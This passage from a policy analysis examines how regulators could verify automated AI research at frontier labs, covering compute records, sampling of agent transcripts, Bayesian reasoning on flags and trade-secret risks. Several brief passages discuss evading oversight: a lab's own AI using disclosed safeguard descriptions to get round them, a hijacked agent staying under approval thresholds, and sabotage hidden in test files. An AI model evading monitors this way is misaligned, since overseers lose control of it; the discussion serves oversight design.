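Anthropic also published coarse figures for safety work, which used about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research in the week from 13 to 20 July. One week is a small sample, and an inspector would want to choose the week.

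### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. As evidence, it published several measurements of how its research staff use agents, most with data up to July or August.

Its headline figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures running time. At eight hours per workday, that is almost 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time can fall as automation advances, because a faster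 model finishes the same job in fewer hours.

Spending figures have a similar problem, because they would change if OpenAI changed the prices it charges customers. At those prices, the median researcher, ranked by agent usage, now uses more than $600 worth of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a good deal since the count began in January 2025.

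OpenAI also used another Epoch AI classification to sort its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It measured each phase in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Output in every phase grew between January and August, and high-level planning stayed a tiny fraction of the total. People may still do the planning, but these figures don't establish that. A decision to drop one line of research and double the compute for another takes a few sentences, while the code to carry it out may take thousands of lines, so a small share of the tokens could include a large share of the decisions.

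The success rate comes closest to measuring who does the research. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and these tasks are shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition of an intern. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. These may include many of the most open-ended tasks, where agents perhaps do worse.

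An outside inspector could check much of this from machine records, which show when each agent started and stopped work, how many experiments were run and how many tokens were used. The inspector could total these without reading any content. The inspector would also need staff lists, because OpenAI uses "researcher" for everybody in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A narrower definition would raise the ratio of agent time to human time. To check the success rates, somebody would have to read a sample of the tasks and judge whether the classifier was right.

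Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments reported that fewer people were coming in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the traffic. These figures may be among OpenAI's more convincing evidence because nobody produced them for a regulator, which makes them harder to present misleadingly. They would still need interpretation, since better software could also lead to fewer questions.

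### Errors that more data won't fix

Both companies chose what to measure, measured it themselves and decided what to publish. Outside review can reveal weaknesses in such evidence. In an earlier case, from February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's argument. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of the size of the sample, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's earlier research had also found that people's confidence in their answers to such surveys is a poor guide to how often they are right.

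For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, as well as the public text. The review allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but it still criticised the survey. None of this suggests dishonesty at Anthropic, which gave the reviewers this access. But a regulator who had received only the summary could not have discovered how weak the survey was.

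Even honest companies' records can be hard to compare if they categorise the same work differently. One company may file an agent that repairs a broken training run under "training", another under "internal inference" and a third under "operations". In the press coverage of Anthropic's figures, Mint describes the 6 and 12 per cent of compute as going to safety work, while Ghaffary describes them as going to safety monitoring, which is narrower. If two companies had described their own figures in these two ways, a regulator comparing them would have been comparing different activities. Common definitions would help, and so would outside organisations that collect the data by the same method everywhere, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

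Most of the records are also delayed, describing automation that has already happened. Anthropic's index rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, so a regulator who received a report every half-year would have had no warning between those two figures. Monthly reports would be better, but they would not solve the problem entirely, because the relation between automation and the speed of research may be far from linear.

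Chan and colleagues explain why with the idea of a bottleneck. A project might take people 100 hours, with 90 spent on code, experiments and analysis and 10 on choosing a direction and checking the results. If agents take over the first 90 hours of work and do it a hundred times faster, that part takes less than an hour. People still spend 10 hours on the rest, so the project takes almost 11 hours, about nine times faster than before. If agents then take over the remaining work at the same speed, the whole project takes one hour. The automated share of the work rises only from 90 to 100 per cent, which looks modest on a chart, but research speeds up another elevenfold.

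There are signs of such a bottleneck today. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing goals. That gap may be closing. According to The Next Web, in an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

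Inspectors should therefore track each remaining human step separately and worry less about the average. Evidence in an approval log that people have stopped choosing the direction of research would deserve more attention than a rise from 26 to 40 per cent on an index. It is unclear whether tracking these steps would give inspectors enough warning. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It still recommends collecting such indicators more systematically, because existing evidence is too thin to measure or forecast automated research.

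### Small experiments

Compute records are least useful for small experiments. The main evidence is Barnett's finding that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less compute than eight H100s can supply. Scher also gives this limit as a total of around 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would complete in about four days.

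In a company with 100,000 such chips, eight are 0.008 per cent of the total, a share that would be lost to rounding in any compute allocation. A rule that requires approval above 1,000 GPUs would not cover them. A complete list of jobs would include the experiment, but also a great many others of the same size, so its size would not mark it as important. Such experiments are even harder to detect outside the known companies. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

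Compute records are still useful. Many ideas fail at large scale, a point for which Scher cites an interview with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google. A company that discovers something on eight chips will therefore normally want to test it in a larger run before risking a flagship model on it, and that run will be visible in the compute records.

Some of the research cited for this point is weaker evidence than it seems. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. In a tiny training run of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result. In a run with thirty times as many operations, it needed 26 times less. But a single H100 could do even the larger run in a couple of minutes, so researchers could have noticed that the advantage grew with scale without using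 a large cluster. Scher acknowledges that it is not publicly known how far compute limits frontier research.

Automated research may also use more compute than Barnett's figure suggests, because his figure covers only ideas good enough to end up in a major model. The agent in the imagined night tried sixteen data mixes to find two promising ones, and a company running thousands of such agents would use far more compute in total than any one success required. That total might be visible even where the individual experiments are not. It would indicate a lot of experimenting, but not whether people or AI agents did it.

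### How much is a warning worth?

Any of these records can mislead, so a regulator would probably treat an odd pattern as a reason to look further. The pattern is weaker evidence of a breach when breaches are rare, which people tend to forget when they hear that a test is 80 per cent accurate.

Take some invented numbers. A regulator carries out 1,000 inspections over many years, and in 5 per cent of them the company is breaking the rule. The coarse records raise a flag in 80 per cent of the cases where there is a breach. They also raise one in 10 per cent of the cases where there is none, because somebody mislabelled a job, the price of compute went up or a safety test looked like research. There are then 50 breaches, of which the records flag 40, and 950 innocent cases, of which they flag 95. The chance that a flagged company is in breach is

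$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.040}{0.135} \approx 30\%$$

A flagged company is about six times as likely to be in breach as it seemed before the flag, but seven out of ten flagged companies have done nothing wrong. Fining a company on this basis would be unjust, but asking it for an explanation would be reasonable, and reading a few transcripts might be too.

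The result depends heavily on the share of companies breaking the rule. If a fifth were, a flagged company would have a 67 per cent chance of being in breach. Falsified records would lower the chance, and the companies that a regulator most wants to catch have the least trustworthy records. If companies in breach disguised their records well enough that only 20 per cent of them were flagged, 40 of the original 50 would escape, and a flagged company would have a less than 10 per cent chance of being in breach.

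### Checks that do not depend on the records

Some evidence, such as chip counts and electricity use, doesn't depend on how the company labels its jobs. A site with 10,000 GPUs can supply at most 240,000 GPU-hours a day. If the company's records account for 180,000, the other 60,000 should be idle time, and idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. A meter reading close to the maximum would contradict the records. The meter can't show whether busy chips are doing research or serving customers, so it wouldn't reveal a job filed under the wrong heading. To find one, an inspector could compare the compute listed under "customers" with what the company billed them for.

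Inspectors can learn things that meters don't record by interviewing researchers separately and asking who chose last month's experiments and who read the results. An employee can say that nobody has refused an agent's request since spring without revealing a training recipe. Scher also suggests having five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is going on. He considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

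Whistleblowers can come forward without being interviewed. Scher ranks them first among his ways of detecting secret projects. He takes as his example the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, keeps them anonymous and protects them from retaliation. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing may become less effective as research becomes more automated, because a laboratory with 30,000 agents and few people has fewer potential informants, and the agents are unlikely to contact a regulator.

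Tests of finished models provide evidence that doesn't start with the company's own records. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less compute a company needs each year to reach a fixed score. If a company reports the same staff and hardly any work by agents, yet suddenly needs a quarter of the compute for the same result, its account of how it does research deserves a second look. Better data or one brilliant person could explain the gain, so this check, like the others, gives regulators a question to ask the company.

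Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one of these checks confirms 70 per cent of real breaches and wrongly finds a breach in 5 per cent of innocent cases. The regulator applies it to the 135 flagged companies.

| | In breach | Not in breach | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspections | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by the records | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flagged and confirmed by the check | 28 | about 5 | 85% |

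Two mediocre sources together produced a strong case, and neither required a training recipe. But as the first column shows, of the 50 companies in breach, the records missed 10 and the check failed to confirm 12 more, so the regulator has a strong case against only 28. About 12 per cent of the flagged companies that the check did not confirm are in breach, more than double the rate at the start, so it would be a mistake to treat them as cleared.

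The rise to 85 per cent also assumes that the two sources go wrong for unrelated reasons. If the supposedly independent check is an auditor reading the same mislabelled list of jobs, it will tend to confirm the same false alarms, and in the worst case the chance of a breach stays at 30 per cent. A regulator should therefore find out where each piece of evidence came from before treating it as independent. It should also run the outside checks on some companies that the records never flagged, because a company that has falsified its records well will be among them.

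## What would a competitor gain from the records, and what from the recipes?

A regulator that collects a company's records creates a second place from which they could leak. The damage would depend on what was in them. They could reveal the company's algorithmic secrets, or its strategy, such as how much compute it has, what it is working on and when it expects to finish. They could also reveal security weaknesses, for example that nobody watches the internal agents at weekends.

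A rival laboratory would mostly want technique and strategy. A hacker or a foreign intelligence service might start with the weaknesses, because they offer a way to reach everything else. Charnock and colleagues mention that the company's own AI could also benefit. A model pursuing aims its developers had not intended could use a description of the safeguards to get round them.

Coarse records are mostly harmless as far as technique goes, but they could help an intruder get around a lab's controls on compute. An intruder could learn from the records of the imagined night that an agent can use 512 GPUs without asking anyone, and that the engineer on duty approved a request for more within two minutes. An intruder who had hijacked an agent would then know to stay within 512 GPUs, or to ask for more at one in the morning, when the request might be approved just as quickly.

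### How sensitive are the coarse records?

Chan and colleagues give a reason for each of their sensitivity ratings.

| Record | Sensitivity | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | High | Resources compared with competitors; productivity of research |
| AI use in major decisions | High | How the company decides; its strategy |
| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Security practices and possible vulnerabilities |
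| Researchers' numbers and performance | Moderate to high | Salaries and research goals |
| Defects that reviewers missed | Moderate to high | Poor oversight |
| Capital share | Moderate | The basic structure of research spending |
| How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Priorities, and what AI has successfully taken over |
| Staff surveys | Low | Little, because the answers are subjective |

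As the table shows, even coarse records can reveal a lot to a competitor. Compute allocation is probably the most useful single record for an inspector of automated research, but it is also one of the two most sensitive. The staff survey is the least sensitive record and among the weakest as evidence, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey showed.

The ratings, however, reflect a few researchers' judgement, not measured harm. None of the measures includes a training recipe, so "high" means high for a record of this kind. The ratings also mix commercial damage with embarrassment. Figures on missed defects are sensitive partly because they could raise safety concerns, which is why a regulator would want them. A competitor could not build anything with them. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can spare a company bad publicity but cannot stop a regulator from being alarmed.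 They think companies are better off finding such problems early.

Competitors who see how a company allocates its compute can do it real commercial damage. Charnock and colleagues worry that competitors could use the figures to detect a new pre-training run (the long first stage of training, on general data) well before the model comes out. Suppose pre-training takes 10 per cent of a company's compute in February and 45 per cent in March. A competitor could guess that a new flagship model was a few months away, and respond by bringing its own launch forward or offering the company's customers a long contract.

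Competitors who see a company moving compute to its internal agents may feel compelled to do the same. Publishing a figure for that compute could therefore speed up automated research, even if the aim was to slow it down. That is a good reason not to publish the figure, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator.

Records of compute allocation can reveal some technique, because how a company divides compute among the stages of training is part of its recipe. IFP notes that outsiders still have a poor understanding of how capabilities improve when companies scale up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If a leading company moved a third of its training compute to this method, a competitor who saw the records would learn that the company thought the method was worth that much compute, without running the experiments itself.

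A regulator concerned only with automated research could avoid collecting that secret by asking for one figure for all training and separate figures for experiments and internal inference. The inspector would lose very little information, unless the law also limited a particular stage of training.

Some of this information is already partly public. Chan and colleagues observe that anyone can estimate a company's headcount from LinkedIn and its compute from its spending. But many leading companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024, presumably because they saw some benefit in keeping it private.

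IFP wants companies to publish far more than Chan and colleagues do, including how they divide their compute, how often people review each type of task and what data they train on. It argues that the public interest in automated research is so great that better policy outweighs the commercial cost. It would rely on persuasion and does not recommend a law requiring publication. Chan and colleagues, who suggest confidential reporting to governments, agree with IFP that the information is sensitive but disagree about who should bear the commercial cost.

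Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four disclosures that they think offer a lot at little risk. A company would report which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. None of these is a compute figure, and only the review share gives much direct information about who is doing the research.

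### Blurring the records

A company can make a record less revealing by reporting percentages instead of amounts, giving ranges instead of exact figures, delaying the report, or combining its figures with those of other companies. Charnock and colleagues recommend summaries and short delays, and Chan and colleagues suggest industry totals. Each method hides some information from the inspector as well as the competitor. The figures in the examples below are invented.

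A company that reports only shares of its compute might state that internal agents use 20 per cent, without revealing whether that means 10,000 GPUs or 100,000. An inspector can use this to check a rule written in percentages, such as the AI Futures Project's 70 per cent for customers, but can't use it to check a cap in GPU-hours or compare the company's account with the number of chips on site or the electricity meter. Reporting shares also doesn't hide the absolute numbers very well, because a competitor that estimates from spending that the company has 500,000 GPUs can work out that the agents use about 100,000.

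Reporting in bands hides changes within a band. If one band runs from 10 to 25 per cent, internal agents could grow from 11 to 24 per cent of compute without any change in the report, while a rise from 24 to 26 per cent would look like a jump. The regulator can reduce this problem by putting the edge of a band at the legal limit. If agents may use at most 25 per cent, an inspector could then tell from the band whether a company had broken the limit, but would get no warning that it was approaching it.

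Averages, such as the monthly one that Charnock and colleagues propose for internal inference, also hide short bursts. If internal agents normally take 10 per cent of compute, but take 60 per cent for three days while the company runs a large automated project, the average for a 30-day month is 15 per cent. A limit of 20 per cent on that average would not catch the burst.

Delaying reports protects strategy best, because the existence of a training run is no longer secret once the model comes out. But it also means the inspector learns of problems late. If companies report every quarter and hold each report back for another 90 days, a change on the first day of a quarter stays hidden for about six months, which is at least as long as the whole rise in Anthropic's automation index took.

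Industry totals protect individual companies best but are the least useful for enforcement. If five companies of equal size each use 10 per cent of their compute for internal agents, and one of them triples its share, the industry figure rises to 14 per cent. An inspector can't tell from that figure whether one company changed a lot or all five changed a little. Totals also protect companies less when they cover only a few, because each company can subtract its own figures, and if there are only two, each learns the other's exactly.

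These losses matter less if only the public gets the blurred version. Charnock and colleagues propose two versions of most disclosures, with summaries for everyone and details for regulators or outside evaluators who sign a confidentiality agreement. The regulator can then use exact, recent figures, while competitors see only a range six months later. This works only if the regulator can keep the details secret.

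Rounding does not make security weaknesses safe to disclose, so they need different treatment. Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods that shape a model's behaviour during training, which a company can usually describe without exposing a weakness, from safeguards that catch particular violations, where a description might help an attacker. A company can report the result of a test without the detail. An attacker would learn much less from a statement that oversight caught 90 per cent of sabotage attempts in a test than from a statement that it missed the ones hidden in test files.

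Showing a weakness to a few people can also make a company safer. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Once the company has repaired a weakness, a description of it is much less useful to an attacker.

### Putting a price on the recipes

Researchers usually value better methods by how much compute those methods save in reaching the same ability. They usually call these savings algorithmic progress, though their estimates often include the effect of better data.

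The yearly gain is hard to measure because companies improve their methods and add compute at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. The authors work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind paid for the study. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model, and assumed that

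$$C = k \log F + b$$

where $C$ is the capability score, $F$ is training compute, $k$ shows how much capability extra compute buys, and $b$ stands for the quality of the methods. To find $k$, they used three families of Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share a recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

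$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6$$

They also looked at the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not these were the most capable, and got a factor of about 9.

Other estimates are quite different. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, looked at how quickly later models match the abilities of earlier ones. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60 per year for models from 2023 to 2025. The paper contrasts this with an estimate of about 3 that Ho and other co-authors published in 2024, which covers 2012 to 2023 and mainly concerns pre-training.

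To turn a yearly gain into the value of a lead, one also needs to know how long the lead is. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. If methods improve by a factor of $g$ each year, four months of improvement are worth

$$g^{4/12}$$

in compute.

| Yearly gain | Where the estimate comes from | Value of a four-month lead |
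|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Older estimate, 2012–2023, mainly pre-training | 1.4 times the compute |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.8 times |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 2.1 times |
| 16 to 60 times | MIRI, catching up, 2023–2025 | 2.5 to 3.9 times |

On the two lower estimates, a competitor whose methods were four months out of date could steal everything the leader knew and get as much from its chips as if it had 1.4 to 1.8 times as many. That gain would be worth a great deal of money to a company that spends billions on compute, but it is small compared with some differences in compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export restrictions. A gain of 1.8 times would reduce that advantage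 to about 6 times.

The leader's methods would also close only part of the gap between two companies. The most capable models improve by about 0.55 points a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, and better methods account for roughly 0.3 of those points. By their formula, a company four months behind in capability would need about three times its present compute to catch up using its old methods. Using the leader's methods, it would still need about 1.7 times its present compute.

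### How far to trust the figure

The yearly gain is very uncertain. The three Llama families give factors of 5, 4 and 20, and statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50. A four-month lead in methods could therefore be equivalent to having anywhere from the same compute to 3.7 times as much. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the family that gives the factor of 20 but found no strong reason to exclude it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change such estimates nearly tenfold.

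The length of the lead is uncertain too. An earlier Epoch AI comparison put it at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 result in which open models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the lead is eight months, it is worth 2.1 times the compute at the older rate of improvement and 3.3 times at the rate of sixfold a year.

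More seriously, the gap between finished models can differ from the gap in know-how. Open models may be weaker because their developers have fewer chips. But the leading companies may also use better methods in their unreleased models than in anything Epoch can test, which would make their real lead in know-how longer than four months. Two leading companies may also have equally capable models while each knows things the other doesn't. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 points of one another, which is less than half a year's progress, but their developers might still gain a good deal from one another's recipes.

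The calculation also assumes the thief gets everything. Most leaks would involve only one or a few methods, and the gains from separate methods do not simply multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold. A company that already has good methods may therefore gain less from a stolen one than the original owner did.

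Most of the changes tested gave a gain of less than a factor of 2, and the common ways of adjusting the learning rate (how much each training step changes a model) hardly differed. A few changes accounted for most of the total gain. If secrets are like this too, most are worth little and a few are worth a lot, and an average over four months would not show that variation.

### Who could use a stolen recipe?

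A method can be worth much more to a company with a lot of compute than to one with little. In a comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design had grown to about 77 times by the compute levels of 2017.

The other important case is a rule for spending a compute budget. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model and relatively little into more data. Two years later, the Chinchilla paper found that model and data should grow equally. The two rules lead to similar results at the small scales Kaplan's group had tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 compute levels the better rule was worth a factor of 3.7 in compute. Someone could remember the Chinchilla rule after hearing it once, yet it would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars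 to a company that had spent billions on training by the older rule, and next to nothing to a university department.

Together these two changes make up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. This result depends on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain, compared with 22,000-fold in the older estimate. They mention a criticism that the older estimate may be about ten times too high.

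In the imagined night, the agent's experiments cost about $20,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, which a competitor could easily afford to repeat. The value of the result also depends on how much its user spends on training. If the new data mix saves 2 per cent of the cost of training, it is worth $20 million to a company about to spend $1 billion and $20 to a student with $1,000. The worst leak is therefore one to another large developer or to a state with many chips. Anthropic's policy paper similarly calls algorithmic improvements a multiplier of compute, "not a substitute for it". Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it wants stricter controls on chips, but the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues also supports the argument.

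According to Epoch AI's piece on the drivers of progress, most of the recent gains in efficiency might come from better data and not from new algorithms. If so, the data mix could be the most valuable part of the recipe. But it may be less useful on its own than other secrets, because a competitor who learned that the next model's final stage was 20 per cent worked mathematics would still have to get hold of billions of words of good worked mathematics. An inspector could easily memorise the percentages and reveal them in conversation, but would have to copy a great many files to leak the data itself.

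### Do the secrets leak anyway?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that there is less reason to keep a company's secrets from inspectors if competitors will soon learn them anyway. The article supports a plan to give American and Chinese inspectors broad access to leading AI companies in each other's countries. Employees move between companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. States can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks or tamper with hardware before the company receives it. A country that raced ahead would find its secrets "seeping out of its frontier labs", and its rival would reach the same level anyway.

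The article describes these routes plausibly but does not measure how much passes along them. The evidence on each is rather thin.

Publication used to be the widest of these routes. IFP says that OpenAI described the design, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed results in 2022 on how capability depends on compute, data and design. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule both reached competitors through published papers. So the largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured did not stay secret for long, and the yearly rates in the table measure how fast the field improved, not how much of the improvement any company kept to itself. IFP describes publication about current development methods as minimal, so what companies still hold back could be worth more than their secrets were in 2022.

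Staff moves are harder to assess. A researcher who changes employer remembers what worked and what failed, and knowing what failed can save almost as much time as knowing what worked. This might help explain why the leading models' scores are so close. But companies that hire similar people, read the same papers and buy the same chips would probably make many of the same discoveries independently, and the scores fit either explanation.

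Court cases show that companies and governments take both staff moves and theft seriously. US prosecutors brought a case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had obtained trade secrets by hiring xAI's employees. Such cases can establish what particular people took, but not how often others do so undetected. The files in the Ding case were also more about the machines for training AI than about the recipes.

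A competitor may not need the recipe if it can copy what the finished model does. It can do this by distillation, which means asking a strong model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing so through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and claims that they get close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that distillation spares Chinese companies the expense of building their own data pipelines. Anthropic is an interested party, since it sells the models and wants the government to act against distillation. It does not estimate how much of the gap to the frontier distillation closes.

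If Anthropic is right, keeping the recipe from inspectors protects less than it seems to, because competitors can already get some of the benefit through distillation, which means training their own model on another model's outputs. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, and inspectors of automated research would often be looking at work on unreleased models. A competitor that distills a model also doesn't learn how to build the next one. Anthropic adds that even distillation needs a certain amount of compute.

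The four-month lag of open models measures how long a lead in capability lasts. It is at best a rough guide to how long a secret lasts, because an open model can catch up through distillation, published work or independent discovery while the original recipe stays secret. A particular method might leak within a week or remain unknown for years.

A leak from an inspector does harm only for as long as the secret would otherwise have lasted. If methods improve 6-fold a year, a leak that gives a competitor all of the leader's methods four months early is worth 1.8 times the compute, while one that gives them a month early is worth only 1.16 times. So the argument from existing leaks is strongest for older methods that many people know, and weak for last week's discovery, which five people and an AI agent may know.

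Automation could make recent discoveries more valuable. IFP expects research results and model weights to attract more interest from rivals and intelligence services as AI takes over research. If automation doubled the speed at which methods improve, two years of gains would fit into one, and the yearly gain would rise from 6-fold to 36-fold. A four-month lead would then be equivalent to having 3.3 times the compute, up from 1.8 times now. But competitors with their own automated researchers might also rediscover a secret sooner, which would shorten its useful life. It is not clear which effect would be larger.

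IFP thinks that most or all leading companies in the US and China already understand the general technical facts about how AI improves, so publishing these facts would hardly change the balance between them. Publishing new breakthroughs could change it more, especially breakthroughs that foreign companies have not made themselves. IFP gives no measurements to support this judgement, but it fits the evidence from publication and from the closeness of the leading models.

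An inspector would find the line hard to apply, because only the company knows which of its methods it believes are new, and it may be wrong about what its competitors know. A company that wants to limit an inspection also has an incentive to call all its methods breakthroughs. An inspector could test such a claim by checking whether the method appears in a published paper and how many people who know it now work elsewhere.

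## Can inspectors read sensitive material without taking it away?

An inspector can read an agent's transcript on a company screen and leave with only a note that the job was lawful. But Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. Rules about what may leave the building work better for code, data and model weights, which are too large to memorise. For short secrets, the regulator also has to limit how many inspectors read the material and how much each one reads.

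### A ladder of access

Inspectors can minimize what they read by starting with the least revealing evidence and asking for more only when they have a reason. Scher's catalogue includes most of the tools for this, such as company records provided on request, interviews, resident auditors and search warrants. A regulator could arrange them in escalating steps, as follows.

| Step | What triggers it | What inspectors see | What leaves the building |
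|---|---|---|---|
| Standing records | The calendar, for example every month | Compute allocation, autonomy levels, permission lists, approval logs | The records, in an agreed format |
| Interviews | A yearly round, or an odd pattern in the records | What staff say about who chose, ran and checked the work | Notes without technical detail |
| Sampled reading on site | A random draw every few months, or an answer that doesn't fit the records | Transcripts, code and results of the chosen jobs | Job numbers, and whether each job broke the rule |
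| Full content-level access | A breach in the sample, records that contradict the electricity meter, a whistleblower's report or a serious incident | Anything related to the suspicion | Findings, and sealed copies of the evidence if the case goes to court |

On the imagined night, the approval log shows that an engineer approved a request for 1,024 GPUs after two minutes. He tells an inspector that he read the whole request, so the inspector reads it at the company. If it is half a page long, his answer is plausible and the inspector looks no further. If it is forty pages long, the inspector checks more of his approvals. For each one, the inspector notes only its number and whether a person could have read the request in the time, so the notes contain no mathematics.

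A law could also give inspectors full access automatically after some incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. If the law set a severity threshold, inspectors would not first have to prove that somebody had broken a rule. In other cases, someone has to decide whether a suspicion is strong enough to justify full access. For international searches, Scher suggests a judge appointed with the host country's consent.

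### How much do inspectors need to read?

Suppose an inspector picks $n$ agent jobs at random, reads them all and finds no breach. If a share $p$ of all jobs broke the rule, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest breach rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 jobs, $p$ is 4.9 per cent, so the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of jobs break the rule. To get that figure down to 1 per cent, the inspector has to read about 300 jobs, whether the company's agents did 30,000 or 3 million. At two hours a job, this would take one person 15 working weeks.

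A sample also limits what inspectors learn. If they read 300 of 30,000 jobs, a discovery that appears in only one job has a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample, while a method that appears in 500 jobs has a more than 99 per cent chance of showing up at least once. This suits the company fairly well, because competitors are more likely to already know its widely used methods than a discovery an agent made last week.

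The calculation assumes that the list of jobs is complete. If a company runs 10,000 agent jobs and leaves the 500 unlawful ones off the list, an inspector could read all 9,500 listed jobs without finding a breach. The inspector should therefore add up the GPU-hours of the listed jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have supplied. The company also has to hand over the list before the inspector draws the sample, or it could remove the chosen jobs.

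It also assumes that the inspector would recognise a breach. If inspectors notice only half of the breaches they read, a clean sample of 60 jobs shows only that the breach rate is below about 10 per cent, and they would need about 120 jobs to show that it is below 5 per cent. A breach of an approval rule is easy to recognise, but under a content ban an inspector might read all of a new training method and mistake it for an old one.

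Even a perfect sample can easily miss rare breaches. A breach rate of 1 per cent in 30,000 jobs would still mean 300 breaches. If there were only three, a sample of 300 jobs would have about a 3 per cent chance of including any of them. If a single unapproved training run could be dangerous, inspectors should check all the largest jobs and sample the rest.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

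METR, an outside organization, has read confidential material for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and published its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. A small METR team read Anthropic's unredacted report and questioned the company about it. For an earlier review, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees.

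Anthropic removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and largely accepted these reasons, although it found that one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. It judged that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, but that some of the information in one passage could have been published with little harm. The public can't check this judgement, but it was made by an organisation outside Anthropic.

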